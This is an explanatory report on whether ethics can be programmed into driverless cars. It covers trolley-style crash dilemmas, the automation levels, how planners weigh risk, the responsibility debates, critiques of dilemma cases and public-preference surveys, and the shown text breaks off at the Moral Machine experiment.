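# Can ethics be programmed into driverless cars, or have their makers already decided?

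## The question and the terms it uses

A driverless car is one whose software does all the driving, with nobody on board expected to take over. Most of the ethical argument about such cars concerns crashes that the car can no longer avoid, in which its software determines who bears the risk. Philosophers and computer scientists had been writing about machine ethics for some years when Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, introduced the subject to general readers in a November 2012 essay for *The New Yorker*. Marcus imagined a car crossing a bridge at fifty miles per hour when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. The car can swerve, which would probably send it off the bridge and kill its owner, or it can stay on the bridge and hit the bus. *Can computer programmers account for morality?*, The Week's account of the essay, noted that Google was then developing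 self-driving cars and that three American states had already made them legal. Marcus concluded that an era was coming in which "it will no longer be optional for machines to have ethical systems."

Replies came quickly. *Moral Machines—From Whose Point of View* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog PEA Soup, raised the question in its title, a fair one because the car's owner and the children's parents would probably rank the two outcomes differently. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and its effects on people, began a longer argument on his blog the same week. In *Moral code* (2012), Carr replaced the bus with three schoolchildren who tumble off the bridge's walkway into the road, and asked what Google's algorithm would make the car do. Carr wrote that programmers would find the job extraordinarily hard, because people are bad at turning their own responses to dilemmas into rules,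 and that they would presumably carry a moral and a legal burden for the code. He concluded that "somebody's going to have to program" a conscience even though nobody really knows what one is.

Several of Carr's readers disagreed with this account of who makes the decision. One who signed as Mark answered that chief executives would decide, under pressure to make a profit, and programmers would write what they were told or resign. Another, Chet, thought the whole subject misconceived. We do not credit a gun or a tank with morality but look to the people who design and operate it, so "wondering about the morality of their software is just bizarre." Seth Finkelstein held that society already makes such choices all the time, through "an elaborate political fight involving corporate profit-motives, tort law, regulatory agencies" and public scandal, in which programmers are the least important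 people. Finkelstein gave the airbag as an example, and Carr replied that airbag settings are based on averages, while a driverless car would have to judge particular situations.

Carr conceded some of these points. He told Mark that the question then became who programs the programmers, and he agreed with Chet that a robot does whatever people have told it to do. But he did not accept the argument of another reader, Dan Miller, that the cases are too rare to matter because braking hard is nearly always best for everyone. He was also unpersuaded by Scott Wilson, who asked why a frightened driver's snap judgement should be any more moral than a choice made with time to think. Carr replied that the situations are ambiguous. Two decent people may choose differently and each defend the choice as ethical, so somebody has to decide whose morality goes into the machine, and they cannot decide that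 by calculation.

Carr's best example was a driverless car taking its owner home at dusk when a dog runs out and freezes in front of it, too close for the car to brake in time. Swerving will wreck the car and perhaps break the owner's nose. Some drivers would swerve, some would hit the dog, and some would freeze, and none would be acting immorally by their own standards. Carr then asked what a dog's life is worth to a driverless car, "or, to be more precise, to the car's designers." With that correction, he conceded a good deal to his critics. Two years later, Michigan Public (2014) reported his objection that we put our moral decisions in "the hands not of a machine really, but of the programmers of that machine."

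The journalist John Pavlus, replying to Marcus in *MIT Technology Review*, spread the decision more widely. The real problems with such cars, on his view, are practical matters of product and interface design, within the usual limits of politics and economics, and so "designers, lawyers, and consumers" will be the arbiters of what passes for a moral machine. Philosophers will not. (The words come from Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*, a design consultancy's note on the article.)

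### Three questions in one

These people were partly talking past one another because the exchange mixes three questions. The first is whether engineers can put ethical rules into a car at all. The second is whether a car that follows such rules is making a moral decision or only carrying out somebody else's. The third is who is held responsible when the car hurts someone. Carr's worry about codifying our responses to dilemmas concerns the first question, and Chet's remark about guns and tanks concerns the second and third. Mark, Finkelstein and Pavlus were naming the people who choose the rules. That is close to the third question but not the same, since an executive may set a policy that a court makes the company pay for.

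Answering one of the three questions doesn't always settle the others. A person might think that no set of rules will ever be good enough and still hold a company responsible for selling the car. James Moor, a philosopher whose classification of ethical machines comes up below, thought that robots might one day be good ethical decision-makers, yet he proposed to repair them rather than blame them when they went wrong. If Mark is right that executives' choices about who bears the risk affect how cars behave on the road, then somebody has succeeded in putting those choices into the car, which settles one of the three questions in Marcus's favour.

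This report uses a few terms to keep the questions separate. *Machine ethics* is the project of making machines whose own processing takes ethical considerations into account. The name is older than the bridge case. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) argued for the field, and *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) gave as its first reason for the field that what machines do, and will soon do, has ethical ramifications. An *outcome policy* is a rule, weight, threshold or training target, fixed in advance, that determines how a car spreads risk among people. It may not look like ethics. For example, the distance a car keeps from a cyclist is part of an outcome policy, because giving the cyclist more room may mean giving oncoming traffic less. The *embedded-choice objection* is the claim that the people and companies who set a car's policy have already made the moral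 decisions credited to the car. Mark, Chet and Finkelstein all came close to stating this objection.

### The trolley problem

Marcus's bridge is a version of a much older puzzle. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on one and one man on the other. She thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She asked why we say this without hesitation, yet are appalled by a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Her answer was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, and so should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to help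 others. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) described a case that this answer does not cover, in which a bystander sees the trolley coming and can throw a switch to turn it. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone. Yet Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, while a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. She called the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not the trolley problem. She also noted, but set aside, that the trolley company has made the driver, unlike the bystander, responsible for the safety of the passengers and anyone else the trolley might harm. This difference matters for driverless cars because they have no such person at the controls.

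### Four kinds of ethical agent

Whether the software could stand in for that person depends on what we require of an ethical agent. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor distinguished at least four possible requirements. The weakest is to be an *ethical impact agent*, a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A navigation app that sends lorries past a school would also qualify. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like the cockpit alarm that warns pilots that they are too close to the ground. The plainest example in a car is automatic emergency braking, which stops for a pedestrian without applying any principle about pedestrians.

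An *explicit ethical agent* applies general principles of conduct to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them reasonably. A car of this kind might have one rule against crossing a solid line and another about leaving cyclists room. On a road too narrow to follow both, it would estimate the danger to each person nearby and decide which rule to break. Moor described such machines as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. A *full ethical agent*, such as an ordinary human driver, makes ethical judgements over a wide range of situations and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). This comes close to what philosophers usually mean by a *moral agent*, a being that can act for moral reasons and be appropriately praised or blamed.

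Moor wanted research to aim at explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too much to hope for and implicit ones were not enough. This goal depends on distinguishing implicit from explicit agents, but the boundary is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already allowed that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree. Driverless cars are close to this boundary, so it is hard to say which kind of agent a given car is. Software that estimates the danger to each person and weighs one person's danger against another's does more than an emergency brake, but its designers may have chosen how it weighs those dangers, just as they chose when the brake engages. Moor's scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asked how well its four kinds of agent serve regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

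### Driver assistance and cars with no driver

Engineers sort cars by who is supposed to be driving. The usual scale has six levels and comes from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, where a person is the driver even when a Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates for miles at a time. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, including avoiding crashes.

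SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by what happens when the system cannot continue driving. At Level 3, a person must take over when asked, and still has that duty even if they have fallen asleep in the driver's seat. At Level 4, the system handles the failure itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights, but it works only under set conditions, such as a particular district or range of speeds. By this test, some airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades. A Level 5 system is not limited to set conditions. Marcus's dilemma in its pure form, where no person could take the wheel in time or is expected to, applies to Levels 4 and 5.

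Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, as Božović (2026) explained in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, but most new cars with clever driving software are not. More than 60 per cent of new cars in China now have advanced driver assistance, according to Wang Xuemei (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, described carmakers turning to "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3. SAE International does not recognise qualified or fractional levels, so a car sold as Level 2+ is a Level 2 car, and the person behind the wheel is still its driver.

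Two details of the standard bear on the argument about ethics. A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it, so the division of labour between person and machine is something the company announces. SAE International also declines to call any of these systems "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced of them run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves. That reasoning is very nearly the embedded-choice objection, but it should not count for much as an argument, since the committee was clarifying vocabulary and did not set out to settle who makes a moral decision.

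On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to produce structured evidence that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk" (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026), but someone still has to decide which risks are reasonable, and for whom.

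### How the software arrives at a path

In outline, a conventional driving system works in three stages, repeated many times a second. *Perception* turns signals from cameras, radar and often laser scanners into a list of the things around the car, with the position, speed and probable type of each, such as lorry or pedestrian. *Prediction* estimates where each of them may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. In *planning*, software called the *planner* compares the paths the car could take and picks one, commonly by ranking them with a formula called a *cost function*. Lower-level controls then turn the chosen path into steering and braking.

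On Marcus's bridge, perception would register a large vehicle, perhaps labelled as a school bus, but would probably not count forty children. Prediction would give some chance that the bus clears the lane in time and some chance that it does not. The planner would then compare the *risk* of braking hard with the risk of swerving, rather than one certain death with many, as Marcus framed the choice. Risk here means the probability that a person is harmed multiplied by the severity of the harm. If a death counts as 1 and a broken leg as 0.1, then a 2 per cent chance of killing someone and a 20 per cent chance of breaking someone's leg are the same risk, 0.02. Somebody chose the figure of 0.1 rather than measuring it, and a different figure could send the car down a different path.

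This outline assumes separate stages and a formula that engineers can read. Carr and Chet assumed something similar when they agreed that code follows people's instructions. In *learned driving*, a neural network trained on examples or rewards handles much or all of the driving, with few or no hand-written rules of conduct. This makes it harder to find a line of code where someone specified how the car should behave.

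### Moral responsibility and legal liability

Being "responsible" for a crash can mean several things, and people arguing about driverless cars easily confuse them. *Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame for an outcome. On most accounts, it requires that a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might result. *Legal liability* means being required by law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, whether or not one is morally to blame. In many countries, a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defective product does even if every engineer took proper care. Conversely, an executive who lawfully chose a cheaper and more dangerous design may deserve moral blame without being legally liable.

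Moor added a weaker sense of responsibility when he suggested that we could hold robots *causally* responsible for what they do and then fix them. A worn brake pad can be responsible for a crash in this sense without being to blame for it. If the car on the bridge hits the bus, its software is certainly among the causes, and the company that sold it may well have to pay. Whether any person is to blame depends on what that person chose, knew and could have changed, perhaps years before the crash. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it.

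## Crash dilemmas for driverless cars and whether they are the right test

Marcus's bridge is one of many *driverless dilemmas*, imagined cases in which a driverless car must harm someone and its software determines whom. The best-known ones differ in what is at stake, and an answer to one may not help with another.

### The main cases

The philosopher Jason Millar described the tunnel case in 2014. A driverless car is carrying one passenger along a narrow mountain road towards a tunnel when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the rock beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. One person dies either way, so a rule about saving the greater number doesn't settle the choice. It depends instead on whether the car should favour its passenger over a stranger in the road, and whether it matters that the stranger is a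 child. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) uses a version with an unspecified person in the road, which removes the question of age.

The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the crash would kill a rider with a helmet three times in ten and a rider without one six times in ten. A planner that minimises risk will then steer towards the rider with the helmet. Lin objected that such a rule punishes the rider who took care. It may also defeat its own purpose, because riders who learn of it have a reason to stop wearing helmets, and those who do are more likely to die in ordinary crashes.

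Other cases set one life against five. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) used one from Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a website that put such choices to millions of people. A car can carry on and kill five pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, the philosophers Nyholm and Smids (2016) instead put five people inside the driverless car. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for them, and the car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Someone who simply wants the fewest deaths will sacrifice the passenger in the first case and the pedestrian in the second. Someone who would sacrifice the passenger but spare the pedestrian must be relying on a further idea,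 perhaps that people who choose to travel by car should bear the danger of doing so.

In Carr's case of the dog in the road, no human life is at stake. The planner's cost function has to put the dog's life on the same scale as a wrecked car and a broken nose, so somebody has to choose a value for the dog. Leaving dogs out of the formula amounts to setting that value at zero. This is also the most ordinary of the cases, since far more drivers have met a dog in the road than a school bus sliding across a bridge.

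### How the cases differ from the trolley

Lin thought driverless cars might bring the trolley problem into the real world, and many journalists took up the comparison. Nyholm and Smids thought it misleading because the two cases differ in who decides, who is to blame and how much anyone knows.

Foot's tram driver decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people decide long beforehand what a driverless car will do in a crash. Nyholm and Smids mention engineers, carmakers, lawyers, ethicists, risk experts and ordinary citizens. These people may consider anything they think relevant, but a reader of the trolley case may consider only the five, the one and the means of saving them. The timing could also change the right answer. An anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested that minimising expected deaths is easier to defend as a plan made in advance than as a standard for judging what a driver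 did in an emergency. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Nyholm and Smids cite, added that engineers can revise a car's rules over time, and that everyone in traffic is at some risk, while the person at the trolley switch is safe.

The trolley literature does, however, include planning in advance. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, pointed out that Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the trolley problem, had imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996, sixteen years before Marcus's bridge. Someone must program it either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Kamm (2024) takes a broad view of the trolley problem, extending it to whether someone may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town with few people in it.

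People who discuss trolley cases also agree to set blame aside. A student who asks whether the bystander would go to prison is usually told that the question is irrelevant. The philosopher Allen Wood thought it mattered, since the law forbids bystanders to touch railway switches and would hold them criminally responsible for any death they caused by doing so. Nyholm and Smids thought Wood went too far in dismissing trolley cases altogether, but agreed that nobody planning for real crashes can ignore responsibility. Somebody has to answer for how the cars will behave, and after a crash people will want to know whose fault it was.

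The people on the tracks are also equally innocent, while people in traffic often aren't. According to Nyholm, Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both hold that someone whose recklessness created a danger may fairly bear more of the risk when others try to resolve it. This does not settle Lin's case in favour of the rider with the helmet, because riding without one, though careless of one's own safety, did not cause the crash.

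The difference Nyholm and Smids stress most is uncertainty. In their truck case, the car's software cannot determine how heavy the truck's load is, whether the truck driver will steer back or brake at the last moment, or how slippery the road is. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts. The pedestrian may jump out of the way. The choice is therefore between two sets of risks, and may depend on how large they are. They observe that many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save five.

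Minimising expected deaths doesn't explain this change of mind. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of dying if the car stays where it is, which makes 2.5 expected deaths. Swerving then produces fewer expected deaths whether the chance of killing the pedestrian is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Anyone who would swerve at 1 per cent but not at 90 needs some other principle to decide how much risk to the pedestrian is too much.

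Two of these differences, uncertainty and blame, may only reflect how philosophers have chosen to write trolley cases. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that a case could describe a switch that works 80 per cent of the time, or specify how the law will treat the person who pulls it. That seems right, so uncertainty and blame are reasons to write better cases, but not yet reasons to give up on cases altogether.

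### Doing and allowing harm in a programmed car

Foot's solution to her own puzzle depends on the difference between injuring people and failing to help them, which philosophers now usually call doing and allowing harm. This distinction is hard to draw for a driverless car, because the same planner scores staying in lane, braking and steering with the same formula, and none of them counts as leaving things alone. A University of Colorado handout for ethics students suggests that the car is about to do harm to someone no matter what. If so, every driverless dilemma is like that of Foot's tram driver, and only the number of people harmed matters.

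The British philosopher Fiona Woollard begins *The New Trolley Problem* with two cases that involve no programming. Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital soon. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who cannot get out of the way. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may not push the boulder in the first case but may drive on in the second, even though in both cases Bob's life is at stake and the boulder would kill Victor.

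Woollard explains the difference between doing and allowing harm by what it takes for something to belong to a person. The rule against doing harm protects the victim, because Victor's body is not really his own if others may crush it whenever that suits them. The same goes for Bob's body and car if others may demand them whenever they have a greater need, so the permission to allow harm protects the agent.

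Pedestrians still seem to be protected against harm when a car has no driver, since they own their bodies whatever hits them. One objection is that lightning violates nobody's rights, and on the traditional view a driverless car is no more a moral agent than lightning is. But in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard describes a case, adapted from one of Kamm's, in which a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital and a pedestrian is stuck in front of it on a road too narrow for swerving. If the car stops, the passenger will die because of the delay, and if it doesn't, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks that the car clearly ought to stop, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm. The number of deaths cannot be the reason, because one person dies either way.

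It is less clear whose act this would be. We already treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver's body, so a driver who freezes while the car skids into someone has done harm without moving. Nobody has quite that relationship to a driverless car. Woollard expects that we may have to settle by convention who counts as doing what the car does.

The agent's protection from overly demanding duties is harder to defend. Keeling imagined a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby driverless car can brake, and the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, who will die while the pedestrians escape unhurt. Keeling thought the car is permitted to brake, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. Woollard replied that it is not obvious whom the duty would burden too much. If the car is empty,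 nobody has to risk injury to intervene. The programmers have to write some response anyway, and writing one that intervenes is in principle no more demanding than writing one that doesn't. Woollard left open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. If it would be, a society could reasonably make intervention a condition of allowing such cars on the road.

Passengers change this. Basl and Behrends describe an empty car that is out of control and will hit five pedestrians unless another driverless car, with one person in it, drives into its path. Most people would probably feel that this asks too much of the passenger, even though the passenger is not asked to do anything and is simply inside a car that somebody else's software uses as a barrier. On Woollard's account, the protection that spared Bob from having to help here protects the passenger from being harmed. The distinction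 between doing and allowing harm therefore still applies to programmed cars, but in a different form that nobody can work out from the old cases.

*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) also draws on Foot and Thomson for an alternative to minimising harm. As Nyholm describes their view, the important distinction is between people already involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. This would protect the pedestrian on the pavement without anyone having to decide whether a car can act.

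### The argument that the dilemmas are a poor guide

Several critics think that driverless dilemmas receive far more attention than they deserve. Put together, their objections make an argument like this:

1. Crashes in which a driverless car could choose whom to harm hardly ever happen.
2. When a car cannot avoid a crash, braking hard is nearly always the best response.
3. Verdicts on cases with certain outcomes do not carry over to software that works with probabilities.
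4. Verdicts on particular cases do not carry over to software that learns from examples.
5. Therefore, driverless dilemmas are of little use for working out how a driverless car should behave.

The critics do not all accept one another's premises. Himmelreich, for example, does not think that rarity by itself is a good objection.

### Whether such crashes happen

In 2016, the transport researcher Noah Goodall criticized trolley cases partly for being rare. Himmelreich offered what he considered a better version of this objection, arguing that a trolley case requires two things that seldom occur together. The crash must be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to choose between victims. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If they are working and the car is going slowly, it can choose, but hitting a wall will only injure the passenger, while the pedestrian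 may still die. If the car is going fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, there is probably no time left to steer. Himmelreich said only that there "might" be an inconsistency here, since the answer depends on engineering facts.

This is a good objection to Millar's tunnel, where someone dies whichever way the car goes, but it does not apply to cases with unequal harms. A slow car that can either hit a pedestrian or injure its passenger against a wall still has to distribute risk between two people, and Carr's choice between a dog's life and a broken nose has the same form. Himmelreich replies that such a case is less useful as a thought experiment because it varies both who suffers and how badly. That may be so, but an engineer still has to program the car to handle it.

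Carr had already argued that the rarity of a case does not excuse anyone from deciding what the car will do in it. Himmelreich agrees, since such crashes are certain to occur over enough miles, and the car will do something when they do. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* calls it disingenuous to pretend that such cases will be extremely rare or never happen. If driverless cars one day cover a trillion miles a year, even one case in every billion miles will mean 1,000 cases a year.

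Keeling argued that crash dilemmas would matter even if they never happened. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, Keeling thinks, a simplified case can reveal which features of an action matter morally in messier situations too. He applies this to the claim by Julian De Freitas and colleagues that avoiding harm is the main safety goal for any driver. If harm were all that mattered, the surgeon in Thomson's example ought to cut up one patient to save five. The surgeon plainly ought not to, so something besides harm must count, and a carmaker who programs a car only to avoid harm ignores it.

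The comparison with physics makes the trolley cases look a little better than they are. Physicists can measure where real gases depart from the ideal law, but nobody has a comparable way to check where a verdict about a trolley stops applying to traffic. Keeling replies that critics must give some reason to think that, for example, the difference between killing and letting die matters in the imagined cases but not in the real ones. This seems enough to rule out a bad principle, as in the surgeon's case, but it is less convincing as a way to establish a good one.

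### Whether braking is always the answer

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argued from vehicle dynamics that the best solution to all the apparent dilemmas is for the car to perform its best emergency stop. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that slows by 8 metres per second every second will stop in about 12 metres. If a pedestrian is only 9 metres away when braking begins, the car will still hit them, but at about 25 kilometres per hour and with a quarter of its original kinetic energy. Steering uses some of the tyres' grip, so a car that swerves while braking loses less speed, and it may hit somebody else.

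People in the industry have made similar claims more bluntly. Nyholm reports that representatives of car and technology companies have called trolley-like crashes very unlikely and complained that the comparison stifles innovation. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported the opinion of David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, that the dilemma is a myth. On this view, a driverless car could not, in theory, be unable to prevent an accident, a claim to which the French motoring site responded "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

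The doubt is justified, because a car waiting at a red light cannot prevent a lorry from running into the back of it. Twohig's claim is more plausible for hazards the car itself approaches, since software can keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance it can see. But a child may step out from behind a parked van, and only a car that crawled past every parked van could be sure of stopping in time. Choosing how fast to pass the van therefore means deciding how much risk to impose on children so that everyone else's journey is quicker.

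Davnall's argument is more careful, and for a single car with working brakes it may well be correct. It is weaker when the danger comes from another vehicle. In the case of the oncoming truck, braking leaves all five passengers in the truck's path, and in Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist it leaves the crowd to die. Always braking in lane also puts the risk on whoever is in front of the car. This may be the right policy, but the case for it is partly moral. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reached almost the same rule by considering the distribution of moral and legal responsibilities rather than braking distances. He argued that a car should not swerve if doing so puts others at risk, even if a bystander ought to divert the trolley. And if harm is not the only thing that matters, as Keeling maintains, a full stop could do the least harm and still not be the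 best choice.

At least one company has answered the question instead of dismissing it. Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's cars would always put their owners first, and Business Insider ran a headline about Mercedes planning to let its cars kill pedestrians. Freewheeling suspects that companies deny the dilemma partly because they fear this kind of publicity. That may be true of some companies, but it isn't evidence of how often the dilemma arises.

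### Whether verdicts carry over to probabilities

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that the trolley comparison misdescribes how the software works. She models the software as a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical method for acting on incomplete information. Because the true state of the road is always uncertain, the software assigns probabilities to possible states and selects the action with the best expected reward, giving later rewards less weight than immediate ones. It then takes new readings, updates the probabilities and selects again. There is no single moment at which it chooses between five people and one. Nyholm and Smids called reasoning about risk categorically different from reasoning about known facts.

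Keeling's reply uses the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which the value of an action is a sum over all the ways the world might be:

expected value = sum of (probability of each situation × moral value of the action's outcome in it)

Suppose a pedestrian waiting at the kerb has a 1 in 20 chance of stepping out. Braking causes 1 unit of harm, in delay and discomfort, whatever happens. Driving on causes no harm if the pedestrian stays put and 100 units if they step out. The expected harm of driving on is then 5 units, so the car should brake. If the designers had scored the injury at 10 units instead of 100, the expected harm would be 0.5 units, and the car should drive on. The decision changes only because the designers gave the injury a different moral value. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with these moral values, which a designer needs whether or not the outcomes are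 certain.

This is a good answer to the claim that the two kinds of reasoning are unrelated, but it does not show that multiplying is the right way to get from one to the other. A rule against killing one bystander to save five implies nothing definite about a 1 per cent chance of killing one, and Himmelreich notes that philosophers have found it hard to extend many moral theories from certainty to risk. Keeling grants that risk raises an additional problem. Trolley cases, at least as usually written, offer little help with it.

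### Whether verdicts carry over to learned driving

A stronger objection is that learned driving has few instructions of the kind a programmer could write down, which is what a verdict about a trolley looks like. Roff pointed out that a learning system would have to go through a trolley-like situation hundreds or thousands of times to learn a response. Roff added that somebody would first have to specify the right response, but philosophers have not agreed on what it is.

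Basl and Behrends imagined two programmers on the same team. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving, because crashes with unavoidable harm are so rare. The other wants half of the training data to consist of such crashes, because it is so important to get them right. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even cause more crashes. Suppose both accept, because of the trolley case, that they should save as many lives as possible. If training for dilemmas would save three lives a year in dilemmas and lose ten elsewhere, then by that principle they should not do it. Basl and Behrends say that these programmers have applied the lesson of the trolley case correctly, even though their car may, in some rare crash, veer into five people to spare one.

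Keeling had already conceded much of this. He called the objection from learning decisive against using trolley cases as inputs to a crash algorithm, a set of instructions that tells the car what to do in each case. His defence depends on a distinction that utilitarians draw between a *decision procedure*, a method for deciding what to do, and a *criterion of rightness*, an account of what makes an action right. A person may believe the right action is the one that does the most good and still do more good by cultivating kindness than by calculating. Keeling thinks trolley cases help to find the criterion. Engineers, philosophers and others can then use it to judge design choices, including choices about training, and the car itself need not consult it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) similarly traces the misuse of such cases to a misunderstanding of what philosophical thought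 experiments are for.

Keeling and his critics disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since all of them reject collecting verdicts on crashes and installing them in cars. Basl and Behrends still use a trolley case to support a principle, and the programmers they describe need that principle to settle the argument about training data. The conclusion that driverless dilemmas are of little use is therefore too strong, although it holds for the use newspapers most often had in mind.

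### Attention and agreement

Another complaint is that crash dilemmas draw attention away from better questions. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* describes whom to kill as the question that journalists, regulators and academics raised most often. The novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a similar puzzle, about whom to rescue with a single lifeboat, by saying that the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Himmelreich likewise suggests looking at crossings, left turns and busy junctions, where small choices about speed and yielding add up across every car that runs the same software. His example is an incentive that no crash dilemma would reveal. In the United States, the damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants lose, so a company that wants to limit its payments has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in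 rich districts than in poor ones.

Himmelreich also objects that the dilemmas prompt each of us to say what we would do, when the task is to find rules that people who disagree can live under together. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the rules, but denies that acceptance is enough to make them right. If most people wanted cars to spare the rich, there would still be a moral reason to refuse.

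## What surveys of crash preferences show

If the public has to live with the rules for driverless cars, it makes sense to ask people which rules they want. Researchers have done so since 2015, and one website has gathered about 40 million answers. But the answers change with the question, sometimes enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Approving of a car and buying one

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published the following year. They recruited American residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger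 at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and their median answer was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians, and approval of the sacrifice fell to 23 per cent when it would save only one, as in Millar's tunnel.

The third survey asked people to imagine riding in the car with somebody else. Those who pictured a family member beside them still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, though less firmly. But their median rating of how likely they were to buy a car that would make that sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing ten or twenty pedestrians.

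The last two surveys included questions about the law. In every scenario, people's agreement that the law should enforce the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate its crash behaviour, and 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person does better by not cooperating. Most of us are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so our total risk would be lower if every car minimised casualties. But whatever other people drive, each buyer can reduce their own risk further by choosing a car that protects its passengers. If everyone does this, more people die. Governments often deal with such problems by compulsion,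 as when they require vaccination before a child starts school, but compulsion might backfire here. Driverless cars could prevent many ordinary crashes, so if a law requiring them to minimise casualties puts buyers off for several years, the delay may cause more deaths than the law prevents in the rare crashes it covers.

The drop from 59 to 21 is large, but respondents were asked about a product that none of them could buy in 2015, and the researchers warned that the drop might not last. The question also assumed a private owner. Somebody taking a ten-minute robotaxi ride may care less about how the car is programmed to act in a crash, or never think to ask.

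### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined a larger group to build the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each scenario shows two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves. In a typical case the brakes have failed. Staying on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving will kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer.

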